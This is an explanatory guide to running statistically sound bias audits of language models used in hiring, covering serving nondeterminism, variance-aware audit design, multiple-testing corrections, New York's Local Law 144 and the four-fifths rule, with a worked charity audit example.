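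In a follow-up, Zhu and Zhang found no sign that the model had changed overnight. They sent the requests five times a day on two days. Rankings from the same day matched 80.5% of the time, and rankings from different days matched 80.0% of the time. A repeat over five more days gave 81.5% and 81.0%. If they had compared only rankings from different days, they could easily have mistaken an unstable measurement for a changed model.

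None of the four providers tested gave fully repeatable answers. Same-day agreement ranged from 74% to 88%, and it was 85% for the dated version of GPT-4.1 that Facchini audited. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) also reports that answers on shared endpoints were not reproducible at temperature 0.

A likely cause is that servers process many customers' requests in batches, and batch size can slightly alter the calculations. In a test on a private server with software designed to prevent this, 98.7% of well-formed rankings matched when the server was quiet and 89% when it was busy. Heavy load can therefore produce this much instability, although the test doesn't prove that it did at the four providers.

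Requiring a full ranking to match exaggerates the problem, because a single swapped pair counts as a failure. In the original test, the top choice matched in 95 of the 100 requests, and 98.6% of pairs of solutions kept the same order. An earlier version of the judge gave probabilities instead, which typically changed by only 0.007 when Zhu and Zhang repeated a question. The rankings still changed a great deal, because the probabilities of many solutions differed by far less than that.

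Random differences between individual answers average out over thousands of calls, so they can explain little of the change Facchini found. Averaging within a run does not remove a disturbance that affects the whole run, such as a different server setup for one afternoon.

### Has the model changed, or only the measurement?

To allow for such disturbances, the auditor needs several runs at each date. If the number of runs and answers is the same at both dates:

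squared standard error of change = 2 × (variance between runs ÷ runs per date + squared standard error from the answers)

GPT-4.1's elite-university advantage has a standard error of about 0.026 at each date, calculated from the answers alone. The standard error of the change is then 0.036, which puts the measured fall of 0.10 at 2.8 standard errors from zero. If runs of an unchanged model also vary with a standard deviation of 0.05, then with one run per date the standard error of the change rises to 0.079, and the fall is only 1.3 standard errors from zero. Dividing the same number of calls among five runs per date would reduce the standard error to 0.048. Nobody knows whether 0.05 is the right figure for GPT-4.1, because a single repeat is not enough to establish it.

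The auditor can then test for a change by shuffling whole runs between the dates. Zhu and Zhang did this with their ten batches, which can be split into two sets of five in 252 ways. If the model had changed between the days, the real split would have had one of the largest gaps between same-day and different-day agreement. Instead, 98% of the splits had a gap at least as large as the real one, so the date appeared to make no difference.

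When the auditor compares average scores in this way, the lowest possible p-value is 2 ÷ 252 = 0.008 with five runs per date and 2 ÷ 70 = 0.03 with four. With three runs, it is 0.10, so even a large change could not be significant.

Repeated runs cannot reveal a change in the audit itself. Mohiyeddini warns that a simple before-and-after difference combines real change with any change in how the test measures. Auditors need different comparisons to identify each kind of change.

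| Possible source of a difference between dates | What to compare | Sign that this source matters |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness in single answers | Identical requests within one run | Answers differ as much within a run as between dates |
| Unstable serving | Several runs close together in time | Runs differ more than randomness in single answers predicts |
| A changed scorer | Old and new scorers on the same saved answers | The two scorers give different results |
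| A changed model or service | Several runs at each date, with the same prompts and scorer | Runs from different dates differ more than runs from the same date |

The timing of the runs also matters. Facchini recommends alternating between models instead of testing them one after another, so that a temporary server problem does not affect only one of them. In the October round, every model judged the six pitches in the same order, so Facchini could not separate the effect of a pitch from a change during the run.

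Some providers attach a "fingerprint" to each answer, a code meant to identify the server's setup. Zhu and Zhang found that fingerprints were poor predictors of whether a model would repeat its rankings. OpenAI's fingerprint took 19 values in one day, and rankings with the same fingerprint matched slightly less often (85%) than rankings with different fingerprints (88%). DeepSeek's fingerprint stayed constant, yet 12% of DeepSeek's rankings differed between repeats.

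Even with all these data, an outsider can show only that the answers under a model's name have changed. Facchini could not tell whether OpenAI had replaced GPT-4.1 or changed how it served the model. An auditor who downloads an open model and keeps the same file can rule out a replacement, so any later change in its answers must come from the hardware, the software or the audit.

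## What should an auditor do and report?

Almost every choice in a bias audit can change the result, so an auditor should make most of them before collecting the main data. The table lists the steps in order.

| Step | Error it guards against |
|---|---|
| 1. State the claim and the smallest gap that matters | Treating a trivial gap as discrimination, or a weak test as proof of fairness |
| 2. Choose names, items, wordings and formats from a stated range | Mistaking a reaction to one name or wording for the treatment of a whole group |
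| 3. Run a small pilot | Paying for repeated answers when names or wordings cause most of the error |
| 4. Fix the main test in advance | Reporting the most striking of many possible results |
| 5. Include neutral controls and planted differences | Using the wrong baseline, or running an audit that could not have found a real gap |
| 6. Analyze with the right unit | Calculating standard errors that are too small |
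| 7. Correct for multiple tests | Reporting false alarms that come from comparing many groups |
| 8. Report intervals, and the reliability of the comparison made | Presenting a noisy number as an exact one |
| 9. Record the date and the model version | Applying an old result to a changed model |

Suppose a recruitment agency uses a language model to shortlist applicants for office, warehouse, retail and care jobs. The model processes one application at a time and outputs yes or no. A charity has $5,000 to find out whether the model treats applicants from group B worse than those from group A.

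### Planning the audit

The charity first writes down the claim it will test, which is that the model shortlists the same résumé less often under a name typical of group B than under one typical of group A. About 20,000 people from group B apply through the agency each year. The charity decides that the smallest gap that matters is 5 percentage points, which would mean about 1,000 fewer of them shortlisted a year.

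It then defines the range its conclusions will cover and draws from that range at random:

- names from birth records, if at least 90% of the people with that name belong to the group
- résumés from last year's applications, 50 for each type of job
- wordings from the instructions that the agency's recruiters have written for the model.

The agency only asks for yes-or-no decisions on single applicants, so the charity uses that format and will draw no conclusions about rankings.

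In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 17.1% chose any of their test items by random sampling.

In a pilot, the charity sends 20 résumés under ten names per group and four wordings, and repeats 400 of the requests to measure run-to-run noise. It uses the results to compare two ways of allocating 4,000 decisions per group. The narrow design uses ten names per group, 40 résumés and one wording, and sends each request ten times. The broad design uses 100 names per group, 200 résumés and 20 wordings, and sends each request once. The last two columns show how much each source of error adds to the squared standard error of the gap.

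| Source | Variance component | Narrow design | Broad design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 50 | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| Gap varying by résumé | 100 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Gap varying by wording | 16 | 16.0 | 0.8 |
| Remainder | 1,500 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Total | | 29.25 | 3.05 |
| Standard error of the gap | | 5.4 points | 1.75 points |
| Gap detected 80% of the time | | 15 points | 4.9 points |

The charity chooses the broad design. Four wordings give only a rough estimate of how much the gap varies with wording, so the charity also checks a worse case. If the variance due to wording were four times as large, the standard error would rise to 2.3 points.

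The audit needs 14,400 requests: 2,000 for the pilot, 8,000 for the main comparison and 4,400 for controls. At half a cent each, they cost $72. The rest of the money pays people to check names, remove personal details from résumés and analyze the results. Sending every request in the main comparison twice would cost only $40 more but would reduce the standard error to 1.64 points at best.

The charity publishes its plan before it starts the main audit. The main test is for a gap between the two groups across all jobs. Tests for a gap within each of the four types of job are secondary, and any other analysis is exploratory. *Contextual StereoSet* (2026) makes a similar division, with six main tests per model. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) offers a checklist for such plans that covers the unit of analysis and the exact text of the prompts.

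Researchers sometimes have good reasons to depart from a plan. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) tested four models on hiring, lending and medical triage decisions, using names from six combinations of race and gender. They had planned to correct for multiple testing across all their tests, but then noticed that some tests used overlapping data and left out the duplicates. They disclosed the change and reported that four results remained significant under the new rule, while six would have under the original one.

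### Controls

An earlier draft from the same project shows why the baseline matters. Morla and colleagues divided the spread between the highest and lowest of six groups by the typical difference between two runs of the same request. They took the resulting ratio of about 2.4 as evidence of substantial disparity. But even if the groups are all alike, the spread of six random values is on average 2.25 times the difference between two. They withdrew the finding and now compare the six-group spread with the spread of six repeated answers.

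As a neutral control, the charity tests a second set of 100 names from group A with the same résumés and wordings. The gap between the two sets of group A names is the audit's noise floor. It can be compared directly with the gap in the main test because both are gaps between two sets of names.

The charity checks its planned analysis by simulating audits with the variance components from the pilot. The analysis detects a gap in 82% of the simulations with a planted gap of 5 points, and in 5% of those with no planted gap. The charity also tests the earlier steps of the audit by sending another 400 requests, half with résumés that lack a required license. The model shortlists those applicants 33 points less often, so the audit can detect at least a large difference.

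### Analyzing the results

The charity sends the requests in random order over five days, so that a temporary server problem affects both groups alike. It saves every answer, along with the date, the model version and the settings.

Saved answers allow others to find mistakes in the analysis. Morla and colleagues reported a nearly significant difference (p = 0.063) in how often a model asked for more information about applicants from different groups. They later found that their code had kept only the last of several repeated answers. The results were far from significant when all the answers were included.

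The model shortlists 52.3% of applications under group A names and 47.5% under group B names, a gap of 4.8 points. If the charity treated all 8,000 decisions as independent, the standard error would be 1.1 points and the gap would be 4.3 standard errors from zero. A multilevel model with terms for names, résumés and wordings gives a standard error of 1.75 points, so the gap is 2.7 standard errors from zero (p = 0.006).

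Other studies choose their unit of analysis in simpler ways. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) has about two billion data points, but averages the scores for each entity before testing, so the sample size is the number of entities. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* collects 200 answers to each scenario in its survey experiments and clusters its standard errors by scenario. When Marcuzzi and colleagues tested 54 versions of their instructions, they kept all 1,350 answers to each test item in one block.

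The gaps for the four types of job are 8.1 points for warehouse work (p = 0.002), 5.2 for care (p = 0.046), 4.0 for retail (p = 0.13) and 1.9 for office work (p = 0.47). After a Benjamini-Hochberg correction, only the warehouse gap is significant. This doesn't show that the model treats group B worse in warehouse jobs than in office jobs. Those two gaps differ by 6.2 points, and chance alone would separate the highest and lowest of four such gaps by an average of 4.6.

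With only two groups, there is no ranking whose reliability the charity could report, so it gives the interval for the gap. If it had ranked eight groups or several models, it should also have reported the reliability of that ranking. It words its findings as follows:

> Between November 9 and 13, 2026, the model shortlisted 52.3% of applications under names typical of group A and 47.5% of the same applications under names typical of group B. The gap was 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 1.4 to 8.2 that allows for the choice of names, résumés and wordings. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the data do not show whether it reaches 5 points, the smallest size the charity had decided would matter. The gap was clearest for warehouse jobs, but the audit cannot establish that it differs between types of job. Two sets of names from group A differed by 0.9 points (interval −1.7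 to 3.5). The names may suggest social class as well as group. These results apply to yes-or-no decisions by the model version named in the appendix, under the agency's own instructions, and do not cover rankings or the agency's final hiring decisions.

### What evidence does each claim need?

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| "The model treated group A worse in this test" | An interval for the gap that excludes zero, for these names, items and wordings only |
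| "Group A is treated worse" | An interval that excludes zero and allows for the choice of names, items and wordings from a stated range, plus a check of the scorer on each group |
| "Group A is treated worst of all" | Intervals for its gap with every other group, corrected for multiple tests, or confirmation in new data |
| "Model X is fairer than model Y" | An interval for the difference between the two models' gaps, measured on the same items |
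| "No bias was found" | The size of gap that the audit would have detected 80% of the time |
| "The model treats the groups alike" | An equivalence test with a margin fixed in advance |

Auditors often compare models incorrectly by checking whether each model's gap is significant, instead of testing the difference between the gaps. Suppose model Y has a gap of 4.8 points and model X a gap of 2.5, each with a standard error of 1.75. Only Y's gap is significant, but this doesn't show that X is fairer. The gaps differ by 2.3 points. If the audits used separate items, the standard error of that difference is 2.5, so the difference is not significant.

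An interval also has to match the design of the audit. *Biases in the Blind Spot* lists 52 biases as detected, although the 95% intervals for 17 of them include zero. It computed the intervals as if the two sets of answers were independent, but the audit compared matched pairs. The intervals are therefore probably too wide, and the evidence for some of the 17 biases may be stronger than it appears.

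### How often do researchers report uncertainty?

Bean and colleagues reviewed benchmarks of all kinds published between 2018 and 2024, and found that only 16.0% were introduced in papers that used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The share among recent bias audits may be different. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that the 16.0% figure does not mean that all the reported differences are noise. But without intervals or tests, readers can't tell which differences are noise.

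### New York's law and the four-fifths rule

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The auditor must be independent of both the employer and the vendor. The city set enforcement to begin on July 5, 2023, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York City Issues Final Rule on AI Bias Audit Law* (2023).

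The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) tells auditors to compare categories of sex, categories of race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. For each category:

impact ratio = selection rate of the category ÷ selection rate of the most selected category

If the tool gives scores instead of decisions, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of the category that scores above the median for all applicants.

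The rule sets no minimum ratio and does not require confidence intervals. It normally requires data on real applicants, but allows test data if there is too little real data for a "statistically significant bias audit". The rule doesn't define this phrase, which is confusing because significance is a property of a result, and even a large audit of a fair tool should usually find no significant difference.

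One of the rule's examples shows how noisy the ratios can be. A tool scores 168 applicants in 14 combinations of sex and race. Three of the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men (75%) score above the median, as do 3 of the 12 Asian women (25%), so the women's impact ratio is 0.33. If the fourth man had also scored above the median, the highest rate would have been 100%, and the women's ratio would have fallen to 0.25 with no change in their own scores. Even if the tool treated all 14 groups alike, about two-thirds of samples with these group sizes would produce a ratio of 0.33 or lower. The group of four makes up 2.4% of the data, so the optional exclusion for categories below 2% would not remove it.

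The city's calculation follows the 1978 federal guidelines on employee selection, which are also the source of the four-fifths rule. As issued, the guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but only as a rule of thumb. A smaller difference can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant.

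An auditor who applies only the 0.8 threshold ignores these qualifications. Morla and colleagues observe that the threshold alone does not account for sampling error. In their study, the ratio fell below 0.8 in one of 34 combinations of model, field and instructions. There, the model advanced 50% of candidates with White men's names and 64.6% of those with Black women's names, a ratio of 0.77. The result comes from only 24 invented profiles, and the researchers treat it as a reason to look further, not as a finding of adverse impact.

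The charity's result has the opposite pattern. Its ratio is 47.5 ÷ 52.3 = 0.91, with an interval of about 0.84 to 0.97, so the model passes the four-fifths test even though the gap is statistically significant. An auditor should report both the ratio and the gap, each with an interval.

### Guidance from NIST and the EU AI Act

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on all similar questions. Two language models may differ significantly on the benchmark's questions but not on the wider set. NIST demonstrates multilevel statistical models on results from 22 language models and three benchmarks, and urges evaluators to disclose their statistical assumptions.

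The report is about accuracy, not social bias, but the same distinction applies between a gap for the names tested and a gap for all the names in the range. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a broader draft guide for voluntary use, which was open for comment until March 31, 2026.

The European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties on high-risk systems, but lawmakers have postponed them. The law firm Cooley reports that the regulation postponing them came into force on July 27, 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

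The amendment also extends the legal basis for processing some personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This matters for audits of real applicants because an auditor has to know or estimate each applicant's ethnicity to compare ethnic groups. The act sets no numerical limit on gaps between groups, so auditors will still have to justify the margins they choose.

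### Do these demands price out small auditors?

Although a nine-step procedure could leave auditing to large companies and well-funded laboratories, the cost of requests is rarely the obstacle. Morla and colleagues say their benchmark costs less than ten dollars per model to run, and they cite a method that reached a target level of error with up to 40 times fewer requests than ordinary stratified sampling. Free software can do some of the statistics. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents evalstats, an open-source tool that calculates intervals and uses a sample of human labels to correct errors made by a language model judge.

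Skilled work costs more because someone has to find suitable names, prepare résumés and label answers, and an auditor can't rely on free software to choose which range of names to sample. A small employer auditing real applicants also can't create more of them to enlarge the sample. New York's rule helps by allowing several employers to combine their data.

An auditor with few resources can also make a narrower claim. A journalist who tests ten names with one wording of the instruction can report that the model favored some of those names over others under that wording, and publish the model's answers so that others can add more names. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) recommends reporting a null result from too small a sample as underpowered. The paper is about tests of a model's internal representations, but its advice also applies if the journalist finds no difference.

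### Can companies dismiss every finding as noise?

A company that dislikes a result may demand more names, more wordings and another correction. Intervals limit such objections by showing whether chance could plausibly explain the result. If the charity had used the narrow design and found the same gap of 4.8 points, the interval would have run from −5.8 to 15.4. The agency could fairly say that the gap might be due to chance, but not that its model was fair, because the data would also fit a gap of 15 points. With the broad design, chance is not a plausible explanation.

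A company that blames noise for a finding of bias can usually test that explanation by repeating the audit with new names, which takes few requests. Regulators could require this test.

Companies may gain more by choosing what to audit. *Bias in the Tails*, which examines résumé summaries written by language models, warns against "selective auditing". It found that the factual parts of the summaries were stable when the name changed, while bias was concentrated in the evaluative parts. A company could audit only the factual parts and publish a precise, reassuring result. Someone outside the company should therefore help decide what the audit covers.

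Even an independent and precise audit can test the wrong outcome. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, which predicted future health care costs instead of medical need. Because health systems had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. A measure closer to need would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. An audit that checked only whether the algorithm predicted costs equally well for both groups could have passed it, and a larger sample would have made that result look more convincing.
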